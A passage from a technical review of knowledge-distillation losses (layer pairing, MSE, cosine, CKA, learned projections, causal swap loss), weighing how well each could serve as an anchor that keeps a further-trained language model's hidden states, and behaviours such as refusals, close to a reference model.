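Matching only the middle layers worked as well as matching all of them, and matching only the early layers did not help. Kim and colleagues argue that the model combines the image with the text in its middle layers.

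They also compared ways of pairing the middle layers. Pairing each student layer with one evenly spaced teacher layer gave 65.6 on compositional reasoning, and choosing pairs by the distance between layers gave 65.7. Matching each student layer to the average of several neighbouring teacher layers gave 66.7. The choice of pairing therefore changed the score by about one point, compared with three points for the choice of which part of the network to match.

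This suggests that developers should anchor the layers that carry the ability they want to preserve. The layers that carry refusals in a language model may not correspond to the middle layers of an image model, so developers would have to find them by experiment.

### Which layers to anchor

Several of these students did as well or better when some of their layers had no target. This may be partly because a six-layer student has to do the work of 12 layers and needs some layers free to reorganise the computation. A full-sized copy doesn't have to do this, so that part of the explanation may not apply to anchoring, although the copy still needs room to learn the new task.

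The hidden states at layer 20 depend on all the layers below it, so anchoring them also limits how those layers can change, at least on the texts being compared. But if a model detects harmful requests by layer 20 and turns this into a refusal by layer 30, an anchor on layer 20 might preserve the detection while further training removes the refusal. Anchoring the last layer would protect both on those texts, but with the loss of flexibility that Romero and colleagues warned about.

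RAIL-KD suggests a way to cover the whole network with little computation. At each training step, developers could draw a few layers at random and compare each with its counterpart in the reference. Over many steps, the penalty would reach every layer, including those that a fixed choice, such as every fifth layer, would leave out. The RAIL-KD experiments don't show whether this would limit drift as effectively as anchoring all the layers at once.

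The strength of the penalty will probably need more careful tuning than it did in compression. Haidar and colleagues weighted all layers equally, and did the same for the three losses: training labels, output matching and hidden-layer matching. Changing these weights did not significantly improve results. Their student had the same task as its teacher, so the three losses were unlikely to conflict. An anchor does conflict with the new training, and the right weight may differ from layer to layer.

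## How should the distance between two hidden states be measured?

After choosing which layers to anchor, developers still have to choose how to measure the distance between the two models' hidden states. This choice matters because the penalty only discourages changes that increase the measured distance. A rearrangement of features that is harmless in a compression student may be drift that an anchor should prevent.

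### Six distances and what they ignore

Let $h$ be a token's hidden state in the model being trained and $r$ its hidden state in the reference. The MSE between them is zero only if every entry is equal, so it ignores nothing. A common variant divides each vector by its length first:

$$\left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \frac{r}{\|r\|} \right\|^2 = 2\,\big(1 - \cos(h, r)\big), \qquad \cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\| \, \|r\|}$$

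Squared error between normalised hidden states is twice DistilBERT's cosine loss. Both ignore a change in a vector's length, but not a rotation. Ignoring length does little harm at the last layer, because most current models normalise the final hidden state before computing the logits. It matters more in the middle of the network, where later layers add corrections to the vector, and these have less effect on a longer vector.

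Constant factors still affect how large the penalty's weight should be, so a weight tuned for one distance is a poor guide for another. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also divide the normalised error by the number of entries. For two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, this made the hidden-state loss about 1,800 times smaller than the output loss, so they gave it a weight of 1,000.

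A contrastive loss also compares each hidden state with those of other texts. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *LRC-BERT*, drew $K$ other training examples at random for each text and used the teacher's hidden states for them, $n_1, \dots, n_K$, as negatives. With $g(a, b) = 1 - \cos(a, b)$, their loss simplifies to

$$L_C = 1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\, g(h, r) - \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} g(h, n_i)$$

Training moves $h$ towards $r$ and away from the negatives. Like the cosine loss, this loss ignores the vectors' length, but it adds pressure to keep different texts apart. It is a flawed anchor because it is usually not at its minimum when $h$ equals $r$. With a single negative at right angles to $r$, the minimum is 18 degrees away from $r$, so the penalty would push a perfect copy away from the reference. In compression, Fu and colleagues' student averaged 77.5 on GLUE, against 76.5 for a TinyBERT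 of the same size. They also perturbed the word embeddings during training to make the student more robust, so the lead may not come from the contrastive loss.

The learned projection that TinyBERT uses gives a fifth distance:

$$\min_W \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}(W h_i,\, r_i)$$

If training multiplies every hidden state by the same invertible matrix, $W$ can learn the inverse. This distance is therefore unaffected by rotation, overall scaling or any other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others.

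Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. Let $H$ and $R$ contain the two models' states for the same $n$ tokens, one row per token, after subtracting each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, R) = \frac{\|H^{\top} R\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top} H\|_F \, \|R^{\top} R\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ or $1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}}$. CKA equals the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, one for each model. These resemble MiniLM's tables, but they have no softmax and can include tokens from several texts. Like MiniLM's loss, CKA ignores rotation. It also ignores multiplying all the states by one number, or adding the same vector to all of them, but it does not ignore every linear map.

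*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks. CKA doesn't ignore every invertible linear map, because the paper showed that a measure that does can't make meaningful comparisons when the hidden states have more entries than there are data points. For example, with 1,000 tokens and 2,560 entries per state, a projection can normally fit any target exactly.

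The table applies four of the distances to a small example. In the reference, four tokens have the hidden states (100, 1), (100, −1), (−100, 1) and (−100, −1).

| Change to all four states | MSE | Cosine loss | MSE with the best projection | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double them | 5,000.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotate them by 90 degrees | 10,001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the second entry | 2 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
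| Set the second entry to zero | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.000000005 |

Erasing the second entry destroys information that no projection can restore, so the projected error is as large as the plain MSE. CKA barely changes because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, and the first entry has 10,000 times the variance of the second.

### A few very large entries

Suppose the sign of the second entry shows whether a request is harmful. Changing (100, 1) to (100, −1) then reverses the model's classification of the request, but the cosine similarity between the two states is still about 0.9998 because the vector turns by only about one degree. MSE penalizes the reversal, but only as much as a 2 percent increase in the first entry, from 100 to 102.

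The hidden states of real language models are often more lopsided than this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry massive if it is larger than 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In one hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the about 40,000 entries for a short sentence were massive. They always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe such entries as still pervasive and found that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward network controls whether they appear.

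With values like these, very few entries can account for most of the squared error. A 1 percent change in LLaMA2-7B's largest entry adds about 690 to the sum of squares, as much as reversing the sign of 4,300 entries of median size.

Leaving the large entries out of the penalty may not be safe, because the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. The entries work as constants, so a model needs them present but gets little information from their exact size.

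Yang and colleagues tested how removing the large entries affects similarity scores and training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to match the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher at every layer, using a fixed projection. Before training, CKA between the two models' middle layers was already 0.99, although the student solved 24.5 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and the teacher solved 82.9 percent. The cosine similarity after projection was 0.88 at the first training step but only 0.29 without the largest dimensions, so much of the apparent agreement came from a few dimensions.

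During training, the student's accuracy first rose to 46 percent and then fell to 11, while the cosine similarity kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98. Leaving the large dimensions out of the loss lowered the final accuracy to 5.6 percent. When the student also matched the teacher's outputs, the same change lowered accuracy from 55.6 to 45.3 percent. So although removing these dimensions made the measurement less misleading, it made the training target worse. The collapse may be weak evidence about anchoring, though, since it didn't happen with two models that shared an architecture and an origin.

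A gentler remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its average in the reference and dividing by its typical spread. Suppose the first entry averages 100 with a spread of 5 across texts, and the second averages 0 with a spread of 1. Then (100, 1) and (100, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is −1. The MSE for the reversal is still 2, but the MSE for the increase from 100 to 102 falls from 2 to 0.08. Massive activations need separate treatment because they occur at so few tokens. Developers could compute the starting token's average and spread separately, or compare it with the reference only occasionally, since in a model that writes text its hidden state doesn't depend on the words after it.

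Standardising also magnifies small entries that have no effect on behaviour. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) argues that hidden states matter only through their effect on the model's output. By that standard, neither an entry's size nor its spread is the right weight, but both take much less compute to calculate than its effect on the output.

### CKA compared with a learned projection

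*Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) compared CKA with a learned projection for students narrower than their teachers. Every student learned from the training text and the teacher's output probabilities. One version had no hidden-layer loss, another added MSE through a learned projection, and a third added $1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}}$. The teachers were BART for news summarisation and mBART for translation. The scores measure overlap with a human-written summary (ROUGE-L) or translation (BLEU).

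| Task | Student parameters | No hidden-layer loss | Projected MSE | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (XSum) | 80 million | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 239 million | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| English to Romanian | 122 million | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| English to Romanian | 300 million | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

CKA helped in every case, while the projected loss hurt the smallest students. Part of the 10.7-point gap in translation arose because the smallest student didn't converge with the projected loss. When the teacher was Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-following model, no student converged with the projected loss, but students trained with CKA scored 1.2 to 1.9 BLEU points higher than those trained with no hidden-layer loss. The largest BERT student scored 0.4 to 3.7 points higher with CKA than with a projection on seven of the eight GLUE tasks. On the eighth, MNLI,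 the published score of 88.5 is probably an error, because it is almost four points above the teacher's.

Dasgupta and Cohn weighted all the losses equally, without tuning. MSE and CKA have very different scales, so a better weight might have improved some of the projected runs. CKA's advantage also shrank as the students grew, from 2.5 to 0.6 points in summarisation. In the BART experiments, they left out students as wide as the teacher because they considered CKA pointless there. An anchored model is as wide as its reference, so their results don't show that CKA would beat plain squared error as an anchor. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) does use CKA at equal width, adding a CKA penalty to output matching when training a low-precision version of a model to behave like the original.

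In *LastOPD*, matching tables of dot products did worse than squared error. The hidden-state loss applied only to the last layer and faded out over the first 10 steps. Normalised squared error through a small trainable network gave 58.95 percent on MATH-500, compared with 53.40 for output matching alone and 46.23 for matching tables of cosine similarities between tokens, which ignores rotation as CKA does. Each figure comes from a single run. Together with Dasgupta and Cohn's results, this comparison suggests that no distance is best for every student.

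### Adding hidden-layer losses to an embedding model

Embedding models turn a text into one vector so a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) distilled a teacher with 109 million parameters into a student with 23 million. Their loss was the Euclidean distance between the two models' final vectors. They then added their own versions of the hidden-layer losses from three earlier methods, training for one pass through the data each time. They scored the model on how well it ranks search results in NanoMSMARCO, a small test set.

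| Loss | Search score |
|---|---|
| Distance between final vectors only | 60.7 |
| With DistilBERT's cosine loss, through a projection | 55.3 |
| With MiniLM's attention and value relations | 54.9 |
| With TinyBERT's hidden-state and attention losses | 53.7 |

Each of the three additions lowered the score by 5 to 7 points, although the error in the final vectors was about the same in all four runs. The scores with the additions differ by only 1.6 points, too little to rank them after one run each on a small test. The student was also much smaller than its teacher and may not have been able to satisfy all the losses at once, which would be less of a problem for a full-sized copy.

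The full training run also shows that similarity scores are hard to interpret. Both models produce vectors of length one, and the lowest average distance Vujanic and Rückstieß reached was about 0.3, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.955. The student still achieved 96 percent of the teacher's score on BEIR, a larger set of search tests. In the two-entry example, a feature was reversed even though the similarity was 0.9998. Developers therefore can't adopt a safe threshold from another model or layer, and need to find out which distances go with changes in behaviour in their own.

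*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) reports an extreme case in which students learned by regression on the hidden states of a Qwen3-1.7B teacher. Their training loss fell visibly, but their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 83,248, compared with about 18 for students that learned from the teacher's output probabilities.

### How far to trust CKA

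CKA can fall close to zero while a network does its job as well as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple change. Take $n$ hidden states, copy them, and move one state $\hat{x}$ of the copy a distance $c$ in any direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

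where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which is high when the states vary about equally in many directions. With 10,000 states, an $\hat{x}$ of average length and $D = 100$, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 states haven't moved.

They also took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 photographs and moved all the states of one class further from the boundaries that separate the classes. CKA between the original and altered states soon dropped to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier still sorted over 90 percent of the images correctly. In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. Accuracy was 85.9 percent before retraining, 85.5 percent after they made all the layers score as similar, and 85.4 percent after they made them score as different. They could also make the grid of scores resemble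 a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy.

The opposite error, a high CKA despite an important difference, is more dangerous for an anchor. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a trained image network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained one, although their filters looked nothing alike. They also cite a finding by Ding and colleagues (2021) that CKA hardly changes when the directions in which hidden states vary least are removed, even when this makes probes much less accurate. The last row of the four-token example shows the same effect. Massive activations can also make CKA misleadingly high. If both models have enormous entries at the starting token, that token dominates both tables of dot products, and CKA can be close to 1 however the other tokens differ.

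Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. They don't call for abandoning CKA, and they point out that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, which gives some reassurance about sampling. A stable score can still be misleading if the same few dimensions dominate every sample. A more basic limit, noted in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), is that CKA detects differences between hidden features but not how useful the features are for a task.

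A CKA penalty used as an anchor restricts learning unnecessarily if CKA falls when behaviour hasn't changed. It also fails to protect alignment if a small safety-related feature disappears while CKA stays high.

### A projection can absorb drift

In compression, a projection bridges the difference in width between student and teacher. An anchored model has the same width as its reference, so it doesn't need a projection, and adding one would let training lower the penalty without undoing the drift. Suppose the projection starts as the identity matrix, and training on a new task flips the sign of the second entry in every hidden state. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the model back or by changing one number in the projection from 1 to −1. Moving the model back would raise the loss on the new task, while changing the projection would not, so the projection will probably change. The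 penalty then returns to zero, but the model keeps the flipped entry after developers discard the projection, and any frozen layer or probe that reads that entry gets the wrong sign.

Duan's repairs of probes on updated models suggest that a projection could often absorb real drift. A trainable projection in an anchor would learn a map much like the one used in those repairs, so it could hide the drift that had broken the probes.

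Compression research also gives some reason to restrict projections. In *Knowledge Distillation of Russian Language Models with Reduction of Vocabulary* (2022), frozen projections beat trainable ones by 1 to 26 points on SberQuAD, a Russian question-answering test. This may be because the student has to make all the adjustments itself when the projection is frozen. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a trainable projection only when teacher and student differ in width, and compares the hidden states directly when the two share an architecture and an origin, as an anchored model and its reference always do.

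Developers could still use a projection for diagnosis by fitting one after training, so that it doesn't affect the penalty, and comparing the error with and without it. If the projection removes a large error, the information has survived in a different arrangement. If the error remains, the model has lost the information or no longer stores it in a form that a linear map can recover.

The table lists what each distance would do as the penalty in an anchored model, on the texts that developers use for the comparison.

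| Distance | Would protect | Would let through |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Every entry, but large ones most | Cheap changes to small entries that matter |
| MSE after standardising each entry | Small entries as well as large ones | Little, but it also resists harmless changes |
| Cosine, or MSE after normalising length | The direction of each hidden state | Changes in length and reversals of small entries |
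| Contrastive loss | Differences between texts | Changes in length and some movement away from the reference |
| MSE through a learned projection | Information that a linear map can recover | Rotation, stretching and reversed features |
| CKA | The broad arrangement of tokens relative to each other | Rotation, overall rescaling and the loss of small features |

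## What does matching hidden layers add to matching outputs?

Output matching is simpler than hidden-layer matching because it needs no layer mapping or projection, and developers already use output anchors in alignment training. A hidden-layer loss is therefore only worth using if it adds something. It might raise the student's scores, or it might make the student compute its answers the way the teacher does. Compression researchers have mostly measured scores, but the case for a hidden-state anchor depends on whether the student's computation stays close to the teacher's.

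### Hints and output matching in image models

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, compared about a dozen distillation methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 13 teacher-student pairs, and every student also learned from the true labels. The table gives average accuracy for the seven pairs with similar architectures and the six with different ones.

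| Student trained with | Similar architectures | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Hints | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Output matching | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 73.6 | 73.3 |

Hints did worse than output matching in 12 of the 13 pairs, and worse than labels alone in four. Tian and colleagues kept the hint loss on alongside the labels, as one would with an anchor, whereas Romero and colleagues dropped the hint after the first stage. Tian and colleagues suggest that networks with different architectures compute their answers in different ways, so copying the teacher's middle layers can hinder the student.

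The contrastive loss applies only to the last hidden layer and, like LRC-BERT's loss, uses other examples as negatives. It beat output matching in every pair, but some of its advantage came from the labels, because the researchers drew negatives only from different classes. When they drew negatives from all classes, the loss beat output matching in only two of the five pairs they tested.

Developers could also combine the two losses. Adding hints to output matching raised accuracy in four of seven pairs, made no difference in one and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Both drops in accuracy occurred in pairs with different architectures.

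More recent figures are similar. *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025) reports worse results for hints than for output matching in six of seven pairs, although several of the numbers are identical to those of Tian and colleagues and so aren't new evidence. CAT-KD, which matches maps of the image regions supporting each class, beat output matching in all seven pairs, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Matching some internal targets can therefore improve on output matching, but matching a middle layer with squared error usually didn't.

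### Better features for other tasks

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the students' features were useful for other images. They froze each student and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer, using two other photo collections, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. The averages below cover the five pairs in this test.

| Student trained with | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
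| Labels only | 70.2 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Output matching | 72.1 | 69.5 | 33.1 |
| Hints | 70.8 | 70.1 | 34.2 |
| Contrastive loss | 73.5 | 72.3 | 37.2 |

Output matching beat hints on CIFAR-100, the images used for distillation, but hints did better on both of the other collections in three of the five pairs and worse on both in the remaining two. One student trained with hints was 3.2 points behind on CIFAR-100 but had better features for both of the other collections. A hidden-layer loss can therefore have benefits that the score on the training task doesn't show, and an anchor needs benefits of this kind.

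A student can also learn better features that aren't the teacher's. In the one pair for which Tian and colleagues report the teacher's own result, the teacher scored 68.6 on STL-10, lower than the student trained on labels alone (69.7). Copying such a teacher more exactly shouldn't improve the student on STL-10, so the hidden-layer losses may have helped by regularising the student. Haidar and colleagues tested language models on unfamiliar text and found no reliable benefit from hidden-layer losses.

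### A good start can remove the advantage

*How to Distill your BERT* compares the losses under different starting conditions. The teacher was a fine-tuned 12-layer RoBERTa, and each student had three layers copied from it. One group of students learned from the labels and the teacher's outputs. The others first matched the teacher's hidden states or attention distributions for ten passes through the data and then matched its outputs for ten more. The scores are averages over seven GLUE tasks and four runs.

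| Teacher layers copied | Output matching | Hidden states first | Attention first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| 1, 8, 12 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 77.7 |

Matching hidden states raised the score by 4.0 points with the first set of layers but lowered it by 0.6 points with the last set. The paper does not establish why. One likely explanation is that layer 8 learned to work on the output of layer 7, so placing it directly after layer 4 breaks the computation, and the hidden-layer loss helps to repair it. Layers 1, 2 and 3 still work together when copied as a block.

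The bottom row is also the closest to anchoring. Each student matched the same teacher layers that had supplied its weights. A student built from layers 1 to 3 therefore started with almost the same hidden states as its targets, so the hidden-state loss gave it little training signal. An anchored model starts in the same position, but its penalty is meant to stop later drift.

The paper also reports longer distillation on general text, with six-layer students that matched only the teacher's last layer. Students that started from random weights averaged 79.3 when matching outputs, 79.7 when matching hidden states and 81.3 when matching raw attention scores. Students that started with BERT's first six layers averaged 79.6, 79.9 and 80.8. Compared with matching outputs, matching hidden states raised the average by less than half a point in both cases, while matching attention scores raised it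 by one to two points.

In these runs, copying layers raised the average by only 0.3 points when combined with output matching, compared with the 3.7 points that Sanh and colleagues reported for DistilBERT. The researchers suggest that the starting weights matter less when the student has enough pre-training to learn fully from the teacher.

### Matching the output at every token

Tan, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intermediate Layers and Labels Really Necessary?*, argue that hidden-layer losses are unnecessary if output matching uses more of the teacher's output. Models such as BERT train only on the hidden words, but a teacher can compute a probability distribution over words at every position, including those where the word is visible. Their method uses all of these distributions:

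1. On general text, the student matches the teacher's word probabilities at every token, at a temperature of 15.
2. On the text of a particular task, it matches the word probabilities again.
3. It then matches the teacher's predictions for the task.

They compared this method with 25 others, using GLM, a family of language models related to BERT and GPT. The table shows averages over the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, for a student with 22 million parameters and a teacher with 110 million.

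| Training | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.9 |
| With TinyBERT's hidden-layer losses added | 67.2 |
| Matching only at hidden words | 66.2 |
| Without step 2 | 64.4 |
| TinyBERT | 67.3 |
| MiniLM | 61.6 |

Adding TinyBERT's losses lowered the score by 0.7 points. Leaving out the visible words or the second step lowered it more, so the details of output matching mattered more than whether the student also matched hidden layers. Other methods that used only outputs and labels scored as low as 52.0 with the same student. A weak result for output matching may therefore be due to how researchers implemented it.

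The lead over TinyBERT was small for this student and depended on the temperature. At temperatures of 1, 5 and 10, the method scored between 65.0 and 67.0, below TinyBERT's 67.3. The lead was clearer with a 340-million-parameter teacher and a 66-million-parameter student, where the method scored 72.1 and TinyBERT scored 69.1. Tan and colleagues tuned the temperature for their own method but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, which may have favoured their method.

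### Current practice with pruned language models

Engineers now often make a small language model by deleting whole layers, attention heads or hidden-state entries from a large one (pruning) and then retraining what is left. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to make the Minitron models. They estimated the importance of each part from the model's activations on 1,024 samples of text, deleted the least important parts and retrained the rest with the original model as the teacher.

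Pruned students start much closer to the teacher than randomly initialised ones. A student pruned to about 8 billion parameters by width alone had a KL divergence from the teacher of 6.33, which fell to 0.37 after training on 1.8 billion tokens. A randomly initialised model of similar size started at 12.27 and fell only to 2.34.

Distillation also worked better than ordinary retraining. With the same amount of computation, a pruned model with 4 billion parameters scored 37.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when it learned from the teacher. It scored 24.6 percent when it trained only on text, about the same as the 25 percent expected from guessing.

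Muralidharan and colleagues then added losses on embeddings, attention and hidden states, but found no improvement for models that kept most of their layers. Both Minitron models kept all 32 of the teacher's layers and were only made narrower, so the researchers trained them on the teacher's output probabilities alone. Adding the ordinary loss on the training text didn't help either. The researchers still recommend hidden-state losses when pruning removes a large share of the layers. This fits the BERT results, since deleting layers disrupts the sequence of computations more than narrowing them does.

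In these experiments, hidden states had a fair amount of influence on training. The hidden-state loss was on a very different scale from the output loss, so the researchers rescaled it during training to make the two equal, which worked better than a constant weight. An anchor would need a modified version of this rule, because both losses are zero at the start and their ratio is undefined.

Later projects have followed the recommendation. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) uses only the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed model for Polish, does the same and leaves out both hidden-state matching and the loss on the training text. It gives the moderate number of layers removed as the reason.

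Hidden-layer matching remains useful when the student has a different architecture from the teacher. MOHAWK, the method introduced in *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024), converts a transformer into a state-space model such as Mamba. The student first learns to mix information between tokens as the teacher's attention does, then to match the output of each block, and finally to match the teacher's predictions end to end. As in the xLSTM conversion described earlier, the internal losses give the new layers useful starting weights that they would otherwise lack.

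Output matching is the usual choice when a student keeps most of the teacher's structure, but it isn't always the best one. Internal losses can also help students that already work well, as they did in LastOPD and BitNet Distillation.

An anchored model keeps all of that structure. Based on these performance results alone, developers have little reason to add a hidden-state penalty to an output anchor. But, as in Yu and colleagues' tests, no training loss pulled these students away from their teachers.

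### High accuracy with poor agreement

Suppose two image classifiers are each right on 75 percent of the same images. They must agree on at least half of the images, where both are right, but they could disagree on the other half. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied this gap in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They distinguished generalisation (how well the student does on new data) from fidelity (how closely its predictions match the teacher's). Distilled students often generalised well even though their predictions differed considerably from the teacher's. This happened even when the student was large enough to match the teacher exactly, and the researchers traced much of the problem to the difficulty of optimising the distillation loss. Matching the teacher more closely didn't always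 make the student more accurate.

This may not matter for compression, since a student that disagrees with its teacher can still be a good model. Some of Tian and colleagues' student models were more accurate than their teachers, so they must have disagreed with those teachers on some images. But developers who use an anchor rely on fidelity, because a model that refuses different requests has drifted even if it scores the same on average.

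Internal matching doesn't necessarily improve fidelity, as Xu and colleagues' comparison of TinyBERT and DistilBERT suggested.

### Similar outputs from different hidden states

A student can also match its teacher's predictions with different hidden states. The simplest case works like the rotated values described earlier. Any invertible matrix $A$ applied to the final hidden state $h$ cancels if the output matrix $W$ compensates:

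$$(W A^{-1})(A h) = W h$$

In this case, a linear map could recover the old states. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have a very small KL divergence between their output distributions and still have dissimilar representations, even when the measure of similarity ignores transformations that leave the outputs unchanged. Their result covers a family of models that includes language models trained to predict the next token.

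The KL divergence between two models' outputs can be small even when their logits differ greatly. Suppose one model gives three tokens the logits 10, 0 and −10, and another gives them 10, −10 and 0. Both models give the first token a probability of about 0.99995, so the KL divergence is only 0.00045 nats. But the models rank the other two tokens in opposite orders. If they use the same output matrix, their final hidden states must differ enough to change two logits by 10 each.

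Raising the temperature to 15 increases the KL divergence in this example about 200-fold, to 0.094. This may partly explain why Tan and colleagues' method worked better at 15 than at 1. It also suggests that an output anchor would constrain hidden states more at a high temperature than at 1, although the high temperature would also make it penalise changes to very unlikely tokens that have almost no effect on what the model writes.

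Tan and colleagues trained a student on general text using only the teacher's outputs. During training, they measured the distance between student and teacher for the embeddings and for the layers' hidden states, attention scores, queries, keys and values. Some of these distances fell as the output loss fell, but others didn't. Tan and colleagues take this as support for output matching, because the student seems to copy the internal features it needs without having to copy the rest.

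That is a reasonable conclusion if the goal is a high score. For anchoring, the features that didn't move closer are a concern, because the output loss on general text can't show whether any of them affect rare behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. The student had half as many layers as the teacher, so some differences were unavoidable.

### Swapping hidden states between two texts

A hidden-state loss compares the values of two hidden states. It doesn't check what the later layers do with them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, added a loss that does. They trained the student to respond as the teacher does when some of its hidden states are replaced by states from a different text:

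1. Draw two texts, a source and a base.
2. Run both models on the source and save the hidden states of some tokens at a chosen student layer and the teacher layers paired with it.
3. Run both models on the base, but put the saved states in place of the ones they would have computed there.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and train the student to give the same output probabilities as the teacher.

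With $x_1$ for the source, $x_2$ for the base and $H$ for the swapped hidden states, the loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x_1, x_2} \mathrm{CE}\Big(T\big(x_2;\, H^T \leftarrow H^T(x_1)\big),\; S\big(x_2;\, H^S \leftarrow H^S(x_1)\big)\Big)$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the output probabilities of teacher and student. In the paper's illustration, the base is "I ate some ..." and the source is "The water ... solid", each with a hidden word. The states of the second token move from the source to the base. After the swap, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", so training raises the student's probability for "pizza".

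Suppose a model's hidden state at one token is 1 if the request has a harmful purpose, and its hidden state at another token is 1 if the request contains an alarming word. In the texts developers use to compare models, harmful purposes and alarming words always occur together. The reference refuses when the first state is 1, but further training has changed the later layers so that the new model refuses when the second state is 1.

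| Text | States | Reference | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1, 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 0, 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless request with the first state swapped in | 1, 0 | Refuses | Answers |

On the two ordinary texts, both models have the same hidden states and outputs, so neither a hidden-state anchor on this layer nor an output anchor would detect any drift. The swap reveals the difference between the models because it creates a combination of states that occurs in neither text. It therefore tests a hidden state's effect on the output as well as its value.

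The swap loss penalizes a rotation of the hidden states only if the later layers fail to undo it. MSE penalizes the rotation either way, while MiniLM's value-relation loss doesn't penalize it in either case. Because the swap loss preserves only the model's own use of its hidden states, a fixed probe that reads them could still stop working.

### Better scores from swapping

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three-layer and six-layer students initialized with weights copied from BERT. They trained all the students on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text with DistilBERT's three losses, and added the swap loss for some. At each step they swapped the states of 30 percent of the tokens at one randomly chosen layer. Lower perplexity is better, and the other two columns are scores out of 100.

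| Student | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, DistilBERT's losses | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Six layers, with swaps | 13.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| Three layers, DistilBERT's losses | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Three layers, with swaps | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

Swapping improved every score, and the smaller student gained more. The GLUE and SQuAD figures are averages over 15 runs, so they are fairly reliable. The perplexities come from three runs, and the standard deviation for the six-layer student without swaps was 1.5, so the perplexity gap is less certain.

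Pairing every student layer with teacher layers gave a GLUE score of about 76.7, as did pairing a single middle layer. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from copying the roles of hidden states, because each swap gave the student another set of the teacher's output probabilities to learn from, and the extra targets alone might have helped. Swapping states between wrongly paired layers would have been a useful control, especially since Yu and colleagues found that students can benefit from matching layers in the wrong order.

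In Tan and colleagues' comparison, causal distillation with a 66-million-parameter student averaged 66.8 on SuperGLUE, three points more than DistilBERT's method. TinyBERT scored 70.8, and their own output-only method scored 71.5. Causal distillation therefore improved on the losses it was added to, but a good output-only method produced a better student.

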